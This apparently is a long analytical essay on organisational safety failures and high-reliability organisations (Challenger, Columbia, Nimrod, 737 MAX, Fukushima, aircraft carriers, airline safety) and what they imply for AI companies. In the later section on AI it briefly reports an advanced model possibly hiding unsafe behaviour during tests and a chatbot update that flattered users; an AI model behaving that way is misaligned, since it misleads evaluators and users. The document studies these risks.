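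The engineers' evidence was thin. An earlier flight had leaked soot at 75°F, and Roger Boisjoly, one of the two still arguing for delay, admitted he could not put numbers on his concern. With evidence like that, the decision depends on the burden of proof. Suppose the engineers could say only that the chance of a failed seal was somewhere between 1% and 30%. Managers could launch if they required proof of danger, but not if they required proof of safety. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have proved the seals would fail, because five of the six joints held on the day.

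The dispute never reached the people who could have stopped the launch. Mulloy's manager, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to take it further. At about 11.30 that night the two men telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Mulloy warned him that NASA might lose the boosters' parachutes in rough seas. They did not mention the seals, which Mulloy thought should be dealt with at his own level. Aldrich told the commission that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and two other senior officials.

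### *Columbia*: the same agency, seventeen years later

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing seven more astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing 81.9 seconds after launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board held NASA's management practices as much to blame as the foam. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that Sally Ride, who had also served on the *Challenger* inquiry, noticed "echoes" of that accident.

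*Decision Making at NASA*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, records that designers were at first extremely worried about foam. But managers had always budgeted for replacing damaged heat tiles, and foam damage became part of that routine. After *Challenger*, NASA had introduced the labels "in-family" and "out-of-family" so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention. Foam counted as in-family, so it got less attention. In October 2002 a large piece of foam hit part of a booster. Managers gave the event a lower status than similar earlier events, set a deadline for dealing with it that fell after the next flight, and then postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight.

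Once *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers wanted pictures of the wing. Bob Page, who chaired the group analysing launch photographs, asked the launch manager Wayne Hale to explore getting them from secret military equipment, according to a case study by NASA (2011). Programme managers cancelled the request and apologised to the Defense Department because it had not gone through the proper channels. The team assessing the damage also asked for pictures, and managers told it to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without explaining how. Engineers once again had to prove the danger first, which they could not do without the pictures.

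Spaceflight Now reported that Hale had told Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, about the strike itself, and that Ham later said she never received a formal request for pictures. Her statement is consistent with the Board's account, because the engineers had gone around her team and then left the subject out of their main presentation.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation, quite unlike that of 1986. NASA had carried out many of the Rogers Commission's recommendations after *Challenger*, but managers gradually undid them as money ran short. The Board found that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by more than 40% in a decade. At least one person held three safety jobs at once. The White House and Congress had in effect put NASA on probation over the cost of the International Space Station, and managers dismissed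 doubts about a deadline of 19 February 2004 for launching the station's next section. The reforms also made people complacent, because those who knew how much had changed since *Challenger* found it easy to believe that the shuttle was safe.

NASA still stopped launching, sometimes for months, when engineers found dangers it recognised, such as faulty wiring or cracks in a part whose failure could clearly destroy a shuttle. But it had not learned to doubt its own decision that a problem was minor. Engineers could describe how foam came off but never explained why, and each safe landing made an explanation seem less urgent.

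The Board's comparison of the two accidents is weaker support for Vaughan's theory than it appears, because she largely wrote that chapter, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). The comparison may also overstate how alike the accidents were. The Board wrote that NASA had downgraded both problems before the accidents, but the Rogers Commission recorded that the O-ring joint was moved to the most serious category in December 1982 and described it as still there in 1986. The cancelled request for pictures is strong evidence whichever theory is right.

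### The laboratory that taught others about safety

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) writes much of the guidance on handling dangerous microbes and helps run the federal programme that inspects other laboratories. In June 2014, staff at its bioterrorism laboratory were testing whether a new method could identify anthrax faster. They treated the bacteria with acid for ten minutes to kill them, saw no growth after 24 hours, and passed samples to colleagues in less protected laboratories. A week later, someone noticed growth on a plate that was still in the incubator. Dozens of staff might have breathed in live anthrax, although none fell ill.

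CDC's own investigation, published that July, found that the main cause was the lack of a written plan that senior scientists had reviewed. Staff had used an unapproved method to kill the anthrax, and had worked with a dangerous strain when a harmless one would have been enough. CDC had also had a warning in 2006, when the same laboratory sent out anthrax material that it wrongly believed to be dead.

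A second incident came to light at about the same time. CDC's influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the deadly H5N1 strain and sent it to the Department of Agriculture, whose scientists reported the mistake in May. The influenza team did not tell CDC's leaders for more than six weeks. According to CDC's later report, a scientist had spent 51 minutes on work that should have taken at least 90.

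CDC closed both laboratories and halted shipments from all its high-containment laboratories while it reviewed their procedures. That December, another CDC laboratory sent material that might have contained live Ebola virus to a less protected room. Outside advisers told the agency in 2015 to stop seeing itself as special. AI research groups could easily see themselves as special too, because their members are often the people others would ask whether a precaution is necessary.

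### Nimrod: a safety case as paperwork

An RAF Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a pipe carrying very hot air. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to review the loss. He reported in October 2009 that the Ministry of Defence's best chance to find the danger had been the *safety case* it commissioned for the Nimrod, and that it had missed that chance. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

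BAE Systems wrote the safety case between 2001 and 2005, a team at the ministry managed the work, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, served as independent adviser. According to Haddon-Cave, everyone assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and deliberately hid the extent of this from the ministry at the handover meeting in 2004. The person QinetiQ sent to that meeting had not read the reports. QinetiQ later signed off the work, and the ministry's team accepted it.

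In November 2004 a hot-air pipe burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have made everyone re-examine the safety case, but it didn't. The ministry was trying to cut costs by a fifth, and a former senior officer told him that people had needed to be on top of airworthiness in the 1990s, but by 2004 they got ahead by being on top of their budgets.

The Nimrod had a safety case, a customer to approve it and an independent adviser, but nobody properly examined the hazards. The adviser, QinetiQ, was a separate company from BAE, but it relied on BAE's word. A reviewer who reads only an AI developer's own summary of its tests is in the same position. Haddon-Cave also found much more personal fault than Vaughan found at NASA, and he named the people he held responsible.

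### The 737 MAX: the manufacturer as certifier

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, faulty sensor data triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare situations, then made it more powerful and let it depend on a single sensor.

US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, so some Boeing employees represent the FAA while Boeing pays their salaries. In September 2020, a US House committee reported that several of these employees knew about a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS misfired, and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that they told the FAA. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether one failed sensor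 could trigger MCAS, and Boeing went ahead with the design. In 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know how powerful MCAS had become.

After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the aircraft might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash followed about three months later. The committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey in which 39% of the Boeing employees doing delegated work reported undue pressure.

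None of this proves that delegation is a bad system. The FAA had relied on it for decades while American air travel became very safe, and in January 2020 an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that it was effective and should continue. The two committees disagreed about whether the 737 MAX showed a wider problem with delegation or was an exception, and the record of one aircraft can't settle that.

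Some of the people involved may also have been dishonest. In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud in 2022.

### Fukushima: a regulator that served its industry

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out its power supply, and three reactors melted down. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the accident "manmade" in its July 2012 report.

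The commission found that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant was prepared for about 6 metres. Its managers asked for more research. TEPCO gave the regulator the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The regulator knew that TEPCO had not prepared for such a wave but never ordered it to do so.

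The commission's explanation was regulatory capture. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it knew less about the plants than the companies did. In the early 1990s, another government safety body asked the power companies to help draft the argument that nobody needed to plan for a long power cut.

This case comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test than most allegations of capture do, because the commission obtained documents in which the industry pressed regulators to weaken or delay new rules. But the regulators also had their own reasons to avoid strict new requirements, which would have implied that the existing plants were unsafe and might have helped people who were suing to close them. A regulator that has approved an AI model could have similar reasons not to re-examine it, even if the developer never lobbied anyone.

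### From shuttles and reactors to AI companies

Two papers from 2026 apply this history to AI. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) identify four mechanisms in the *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and 737 MAX accidents: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four are at work in AI companies, so a company could complete every promised safety process and still drift towards disaster.

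The paper's account of the history is mostly sound, though it understates the evidence on Three Mile Island. In 1977, the kind of valve that later failed there stuck open at another plant, and an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in writing that operators might respond wrongly. The warning never reached Three Mile Island. The 737 MAX is a weaker example of sincere people following procedures, because Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived the regulator.

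The evidence about AI is weaker. Competition between developers is well documented, but Barkett and colleagues also claim that the burden of proof has shifted onto those who urge caution, "in a manner structurally identical to what occurred at NASA". The works they cite for this include the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Both first appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so neither is evidence of what happens in release meetings at those companies. For *Challenger* we have the testimony of the man who changed his mind, but the paper contains no comparable evidence about an AI release. At least as written, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected security breaches puts the burden on those who want to continue.

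On false assurance, the paper points out that models can pass benchmarks while behaving badly in ways the benchmarks don't measure. This is good evidence that the tests are imperfect. But in the O-ring case, people also relaxed a standard because the last flight had gone well. The paper asserts that the same happens in AI but doesn't document a case.

Their evidence for structural secrecy is that safety researchers have publicly resigned, some complaining that their company put products before safety. But one of those they name, Jan Leike, was an executive at OpenAI and wrote on leaving that he had long disagreed with its leadership. If leaders hear a warning and overrule it, the problem is more likely to be production pressure, and better reporting lines won't help much.

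The best-documented parallel with AI is that developers write, run and enforce most of their own safety rules, much as Boeing's staff did the FAA's work. But the FAA had legal authority over Boeing and handed part of it over, whereas AI developers have mostly never faced a regulator with that kind of authority, so "erosion" is a misleading word for their case. Outside scrutiny of AI developers has grown since 2023, from a very low level.

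Barkett and colleagues concede that their evidence is also consistent with companies learning under difficult conditions. They suggest that changes to a company's safety policy should follow new information about safety if the company is learning, and moves by competitors if it is normalising deviance. Two prominent changes in 2026 fit different explanations. Anthropic cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework after the break-in at Hugging Face.

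They also consider the objection that AI companies know far more about these dangers than NASA or Boeing did, and reply that awareness is not enough. The *Columbia* accident supports their reply. Few organisations have ever received as thorough a description of their failings as NASA did in 1986, after the *Challenger* accident, and it still lost *Columbia* in 2003.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, cover more disasters. The AUC of the title is a common score for how well a model performs. They argue that no such score can establish safety, because safety depends on the whole arrangement of people, incentives and machines around the model. Unlike Barkett and colleagues, they dismiss worries about hypothetical future AI as a distraction. They pair disasters with AI practice under six "unlearned lessons", but the support for the AI half varies a good deal:

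| Lesson | Disasters cited | Claimed parallel in AI | Example offered with the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | *Challenger*, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety | A healthcare model that used cost as a stand-in for illness and underestimated Black patients' needs |
| Bad incentives | 737 MAX | Safety reviewers cannot veto a release | None from AI |
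| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, USS *Scorpion* | Rapid releases in an "AI race" | General remarks about the technology industry |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms | A former employee's testimony that Meta ignored findings about Instagram and teenage girls |
| Safe parts, unsafe whole | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and guard models | Failures of ordinary hardware and software |
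| Blame passed down | Uber's self-driving car, Air France 447 | A "human in the loop" takes the blame | Prosecutors charged the safety driver after an Uber test car killed someone in 2018 |

None of these examples concerns the training or release of a frontier model, and some of the history is doubtful. The US Navy never established why the submarine *Scorpion* sank in 1968, so its loss is poor evidence about the effects of rushed maintenance.

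### Why disasters look inevitable afterwards

Inquiries can make drift look more dangerous than it is because they start from disasters. Suppose 800 of 1,000 hazardous organisations have drifted from their rules, and one organisation in a hundred has a disaster whether or not it has drifted. Investigators would find drift in eight of the ten disasters. Their reports could all be accurate, but a reader who concluded from them that drift causes disasters would be wrong.

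More cases of the same kind don't strengthen the evidence. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. But the review was about how researchers had applied that idea, so it is unsurprising that they had found it.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In 1991 the doctors Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases where a patient had come to harm. The researchers varied only whether the case notes described the injury as temporary or permanent. Changing the description from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

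Witnesses have the same difficulty. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, told the Rogers Commission he was certain he would have objected to the launch if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it. He then acknowledged hearing on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended against it, but a signed document from the company had reassured him.

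The Columbia Accident Investigation Board tried to allow for hindsight. It objected to Feynman's comparison of launching the shuttle to playing Russian roulette, because someone playing Russian roulette knows he might die, whereas NASA's staff thought each flight was safe. Kroll and colleagues are less careful when they write that the hazards behind famous disasters were "well-known beforehand". Somebody usually did know, but organisations also receive warnings about many things that never go wrong. We would need to know how many similar warnings had been false alarms to judge how badly managers treated any one of them, and inquiries rarely count false alarms.

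Inquiries also don't show how often drift ends in disaster. Shuttle O-rings came back burned for about four years before *Challenger*. Foam fell off shuttles for more than twenty years before it destroyed one, and Nimrod aircraft had been refuelling in the air for about as long when one caught fire. The CDC mishandled live anthrax in 2006 and again in 2014 without a disaster.

Comparing an organisation that failed with a similar one that did not is more informative, and the Japanese tsunami makes this possible. The Onagawa nuclear plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but it shut down safely. The regulator had left both plants' owners considerable freedom to decide how much protection they needed, and Onagawa's owner, Tohoku Electric, had chosen to build higher, at nearly 15 metres above sea level.

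## Field studies of organisations that rarely fail

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations whose good safety records were too long to put down to luck. They chose operations that could easily kill many people but rarely did: the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control, and Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility that ran a power grid and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. They came to call these high-reliability organisations.

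Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use, because nobody can write good questions about work they don't yet understand. So the team mostly watched, following two aircraft carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific.

### On the flight deck

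*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that flight operations on aircraft carriers relied largely on negotiation, although the researchers had expected orders and formality. Officers bargained over the next day's flying and seldom needed a superior to settle it. Even a sailor of the lowest rank had a duty to halt flying immediately, without asking anyone, if he saw danger. Nobody penalised him for being wrong, and his superiors often congratulated him publicly if he was right. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to prove before the *Challenger* launch that it would be dangerous.

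An aircraft landing on a carrier catches a cable stretched across the deck, and crews below have to set four machines for that aircraft's weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the hook can be torn off the aircraft, and if it is too light, the aircraft can roll into the sea. Separate teams set the machines by hand in separate compartments, so a single mistake can affect all four only if it comes from the tower, where other people check for errors. As many as a dozen people listen in, and the experienced ones hardly follow the words but react at once to anything unusual.

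While the researchers were aboard in April 1987, the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th such landing, which means its crew had made about a million settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. Veterans guessed that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues estimated the rate at about one in a million. That estimate rests partly on memory, and the Navy did not document wrong settings that someone corrected in time.

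Nearly the whole crew of a carrier changed every forty months, and the researchers suspected that a settled crew with an easy routine would have grown careless. Young officers arrived with new ideas, older petty officers defended the established way, and their arguments kept everyone paying attention to the details. This is surprising, because such high turnover should have been a serious weakness, and Snook thought newcomers contribute to drift.

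All this training takes time. When the Navy cut one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They managed, but the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. The researchers also noticed that the Navy was very reluctant to admit it wasn't ready.

Air traffic controllers had a quite different job, keeping aircraft miles apart so a small error rarely mattered. But rank became less important there too. La Porte and Paula Consolini described in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991) how colleagues gathered behind a busy controller to watch for trouble and offer advice. At Diablo Canyon, Paul Schulman found many written procedures, which staff from different departments kept questioning and revising.

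Karl Weick, an early member of the Berkeley group, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised these observations as five practices in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). Reliable organisations treat small failures as signs of bigger ones, distrust simple explanations, and pay close attention to front-line work. They also prepare to recover from surprises, and in an emergency they let whoever knows most decide, regardless of rank.

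It is much harder to show that these practices cause the reliability. Roberts concedes that most of this research picks organisations that researchers already consider reliable, so there is no unreliable group to compare them with. She retells a story, probably apocryphal, about an artillery drill in which one soldier always stood aside with his arm out and his fist clenched. A veteran of the First World War recognised the pose as that of a man holding the horses, which the unit no longer had. An observer on an aircraft carrier could easily mistake a leftover habit like this for a cause of the ship's safety.

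The team also studied units rather than whole organisations. Pacific Gas and Electric ran Diablo Canyon, but it owned the gas pipeline that exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people. An AI company could likewise have an excellent testing team without being excellent overall.

Reliability may not last, either. In February 2001 the submarine USS *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese training ship and sank it, killing nine people. An article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) points out that the sonar operator and a technician had not questioned their captain, although their jobs required it. It concludes that the submarine went from high to low reliability within hours. That may be right, but the label "high reliability" predicts very little if researchers can withdraw it as soon as something goes wrong.

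### Sagan in the nuclear archives

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the reliability view against Perrow's theory of normal accidents. He chose the control of American nuclear weapons, a case that should have favoured the reliability view. The people in charge had ample money, strict discipline and a very strong reason to avoid an accident, and no weapon had ever gone off by mistake. Sagan used formerly classified archives to find out how close they had come to an accidental detonation.

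Several of his cases date from four days of the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. This set off the wrong alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin, where pilots ran to their aircraft believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia on a routine mission that nobody had thought to cancel, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Then a radar crew was running a test tape of a missile attack when a satellite appeared near Cuba, and the crew mistakenly reported a real attack.

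Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, reproduces Sagan's list of what each theory predicts. Four of the predictions can be compared with what happened:

| | Reliability researchers | Perrow | Nuclear record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priorities | Safety comes first | Safety competes with other goals | In the 1970s the Air Force resisted new safety devices for warheads because it wanted to buy new weapons |
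| Backups | They make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking | The bomber watching over a radar base crashed near it |
| Discipline | A shared culture produces the right response on the spot | Complete military discipline is incompatible with democratic values | Sagan found alcoholism and drug abuse among staff who worked with the weapons |
| Learning | People learn from errors and simulations | Blame and faulty reports get in the way | A test tape caused a false alarm in 1962, and an exercise tape caused another in 1979 |

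The US Air Force had a radar base at Thule in Greenland to detect Soviet missiles. It kept a bomber circling overhead so the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the base and one of the bombs had gone off, commanders would have lost the radar and its backup at the same moment, as they would in a real attack. *Limits of safety*, Sagan's abstract for a conference talk, names hidden common-cause failures of this kind as a frequent result of adding safety devices to a complex organisation.

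Sagan thought the world had got through these incidents more by individual good sense and luck than because the system worked. The absence of an accidental war is only weak evidence against this view. If there were a hundred serious false alarms, each with a 1% chance of starting a war, the chance of avoiding war would still be about 37%. If each had a 0.1% chance, it would be about 90%. Avoiding war is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the safer system.

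His incidents don't settle the matter, though. The officer who stopped the aircraft in Wisconsin was part of the organisation, and a Berkeley researcher could credit his quick thinking to good training. Afterwards, the same incident can be described as a system failure that one person corrected or as the success of a system that included him.

La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994), objecting to being cast as the optimist in a contest between two theories. His group had described how a few organisations managed to work so well, but had not promised that organisations with the same features would never have an accident. Mascini's *Risky Information* (1998) records that contributors to the same symposium argued rigorously over whether Sagan had stated the reliability view correctly. La Porte's complaint fits what his group wrote in 1987, when they called their conclusions preliminary.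 But if the carrier studies only describe how the carriers worked, they can't show that an AI company that copied them would become safe.

Sagan wanted to shift the burden of proof to people who predict that organisations can manage nuclear weapons safely for ever. They should not be able to meet it by citing a perfect record that, in the words Borrie quotes, "never really existed". Outsiders often can't check such a record. The US military has for years put the number of serious nuclear weapons accidents at no more than 32, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (2023). Schlosser, a journalist who investigated the accidents, says this list contains errors and leaves out key events.

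### How flying became safe

Airlines are the best evidence that organisations can become much safer over time. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world would die in an accident or attack:

| Period | One death per |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 boardings |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 boardings |
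| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million boardings |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million boardings |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million boardings |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million boardings |

The risk fell by a factor of about 39, even though the last period includes both 737 MAX crashes.

Engineering explains much of the improvement in airline safety. Jet engines became more dependable, simulators let pilots practise emergencies, and a device that warns pilots of approaching ground prevented many crashes into hillsides. But Barnett and Reig Torra found that in 2018–2022 the risk in the most dangerous group of countries was more than thirty times that in the safest group, even though airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers. Older aircraft and poorer airports explain some of this gap, and the quality of airlines and regulators probably explains much of the rest.

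In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its way into Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

In 1975 the FAA set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports as a neutral third party. NASA removes names before anyone else sees a report. The FAA generally waives penalties for a pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, but crimes and accidents are not protected. Pilots, controllers and others have since sent in more than two million reports.

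Mascini shows what can happen without this protection. He analysed 208 reports of accidents and near-accidents that employees of a large factory wrote between 1990 and 1995. Employees judged the person responsible more gently the more closely they worked with that person. They were also gentler when the event had left visible damage and a colleague was more likely to get into trouble. Managers therefore got the least candid reports about the events that mattered most. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks warned that rewarding people for having no accidents can teach them not to report any.

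Independent investigation is the other institution that usually gets credit. Since 1975 the US National Transportation Safety Board has been separate from the department that oversees the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It looks for causes and makes recommendations, and its reports can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. From the late 1990s a joint team of airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA began to study data from ordinary flights. The FAA says that this team's work, together with new aircraft and rules, cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Because these changes happened over the same period, nobody can say how much each contributed to the fall.

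Even air traffic control can fail to act on warnings in its own data. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board reported two months later that, between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and airliners near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of those cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA had this data before the collision. The Berkeley group had picked air traffic control as a model. *High Reliability Organizations in a Changing World*, a more recent study of the profession, also reports a gap between the theory and the practice.

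### Measuring a safety culture

If safe organisations share a culture, a survey of staff might reveal trouble before an accident happens. Psychologists use the term *safety climate* for what staff believe about the priority of safety at their workplace. To measure it, they ask staff, for example, whether managers would accept a delay for the sake of safety. Many studies have compared survey answers with records of accidents and injuries.

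Michael Christian and colleagues pooled such studies in 2009. They found a correlation of about −0.39 between a work group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries, where 0 means no connection and −1 a perfect inverse one. The correlation was only −0.14 for an individual's own view of the climate. In a 2010 analysis, Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated surveys taken before injuries from those taken after. An organisation's climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, while injuries predicted later climate slightly more strongly, at about −0.29. People seem to think worse of safety at their workplace after someone gets hurt.

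A correlation of −0.24 means that differences in climate are associated with about 6% of the variation in injuries, and −0.39 means about 15%. That is useful for a cheap survey, but far too little to call a company safe because its staff gave good answers. Sharon Clarke's earlier meta-analysis, from 2006, is a little more encouraging. She found the link held across different settings only in studies that measured climate first and counted accidents afterwards, as forecasting requires.

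Nearly all of these injuries are falls, cuts and the like. Disasters are too rare to appear in such studies, and they may have different causes. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by the former Secretary of State James Baker found that BP had mistaken its falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that the refinery's dangerous processes were under control. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it treated a drop in a chatbot's offensive answers as evidence that it would notice a model helping with a biological weapon.

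Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues (2023), who searched four databases for papers on normalisation of deviance in high-risk industries and coded them for recurring themes. The main themes were growing used to risk, production pressure, culture, and the absence of bad consequences. The reviewers did not estimate effect sizes, and they call their framework preliminary. The carriers were under plenty of production pressure, and the *Enterprise* had years without losing an aircraft to a wrong setting, yet the field researchers saw crews who stayed alert. So these conditions may make drift more likely, but they don't make it inevitable.

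### Could an AI company work like this?

At the National Academies' workshop, Mark Peters of Battelle, which manages national laboratories, suggested adapting established methods such as nuclear safety frameworks to AI. Some former staff of AI companies want their old employers to be run like nuclear plants. Whether this would work depends on how far AI companies share the circumstances in which aircraft carriers, air traffic control and airlines became safe. The circumstances that seem to have helped most are constant repetition, quick feedback, mature technology, steady funding and outside scrutiny.

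An aircraft carrier's crews can set the landing machinery up to a thousand times in a day, so they become very good at it. Some safety work at AI companies provides similar practice. Staff who watch for misuse of a public chatbot see real cases constantly, and can compare this week's misses with last week's. But a company decides whether to stop a flagship training run only a few times a year at most, and each model differs from the last. This decision is closer to nuclear command, where people have to get right something they have hardly ever done. Drills would help, and OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspected breaches is simple enough to rehearse.

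Feedback varies in the same way. When OpenAI made ChatGPT much too flattering in April 2025, users noticed within days and the company withdrew the update. A landing crew learns of a bad setting in seconds, but a developer that has missed a dangerous capability may not find out until someone uses it. Navaie (2026) warns in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during a test, so a pass can be misleading. Aviation doesn't have this problem. Bennett writes that studying incidents has had considerable success in fields with near misses to learn from and little risk of deliberate harm. AI has a growing number of near misses, but it also has users who want to do harm.

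In the organisations that the Berkeley group admired, the technology took decades to mature. Roberts notes that early air traffic controllers tracked aircraft by pushing boat-shaped weights across a map, and had no direct radio link to the pilots. Rochlin and colleagues expected that a large carrier the Soviet navy was fitting out would need several training periods of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and that lives would be lost along the way. The US Navy had learned the same way. In 1954, while it was switching to jets, the Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft and more than 500 lives.

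Organisations can learn to handle a new and changing technology, but they may have accidents while they learn, and a plan to prevent catastrophe can't rely on a second try. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Navaie argues that no such target makes sense yet for AI alignment, because the field lacks records of how often things fail and clear definitions of failure, and the technology changes too quickly to measure. But software is easier to withdraw than a ship, and developers can attack their own models in tests thousands of times without hurting anyone.

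Frontier developers have raised more money than almost any industry before them, which makes money seem the easiest condition for them to meet, but their funding is less steady than that suggests. The Information reported in September 2025 that OpenAI expected to spend about 115 billion dollars more than it took in by 2029. A company in that position needs investors to keep believing in its next model, and it can lose customers to rivals, which navy crews don't have to worry about.

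Still, steady funding may not be essential. After 2001, several of the largest American airlines went bankrupt, yet flying in the United States kept getting safer. Safety rules covered all of them, so no airline could legally save money by skipping maintenance that its rivals had to pay for. This suggests that common rules can partly substitute for a secure budget, but AI companies have few such rules so far.

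The gap between these organisations and frontier AI developers seems widest in outside scrutiny. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute whose inspectors visit each other's plants and grade them, backed by a government regulator that can shut a plant down. The FAA regulates airlines, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates their accidents. Frontier developers are subject to some outside evaluation and to California's law, but no investigator has the Safety Board's authority to take over after an AI accident and publish the causes.

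Research on AI safety gets little independent checking either. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. He coded all ten himself, and with so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Nine of the ten discussed their own limitations, which is a good sign, but researchers also need to hear about mistakes made by others, as the TWA crew needed to.

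## Experiments on warnings, audits and inspections

Inquiries and field studies can rarely isolate the effect of one feature of an organisation. A randomised experiment can do so by assigning a treatment, such as a new kind of auditor, at random. If the treated and untreated groups are large enough, they will be similar in other respects, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. The best experiments on oversight took place in factories and other ordinary workplaces, and some of the conditions that made them work are missing at AI companies.

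### Praise for a lucky manager

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. In different versions of the story, the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager about the same as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed significantly lower. An organisation that promotes people on ratings like these will keep promoting a reckless manager until one of his missions fails.

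The researchers then tested whether reading about near misses changes people's decisions. Participants had to decide whether to take a risk with a rover on Mars. According to the paper's online companion, the groups read the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People who read the extra paragraph were more likely to take the risk.

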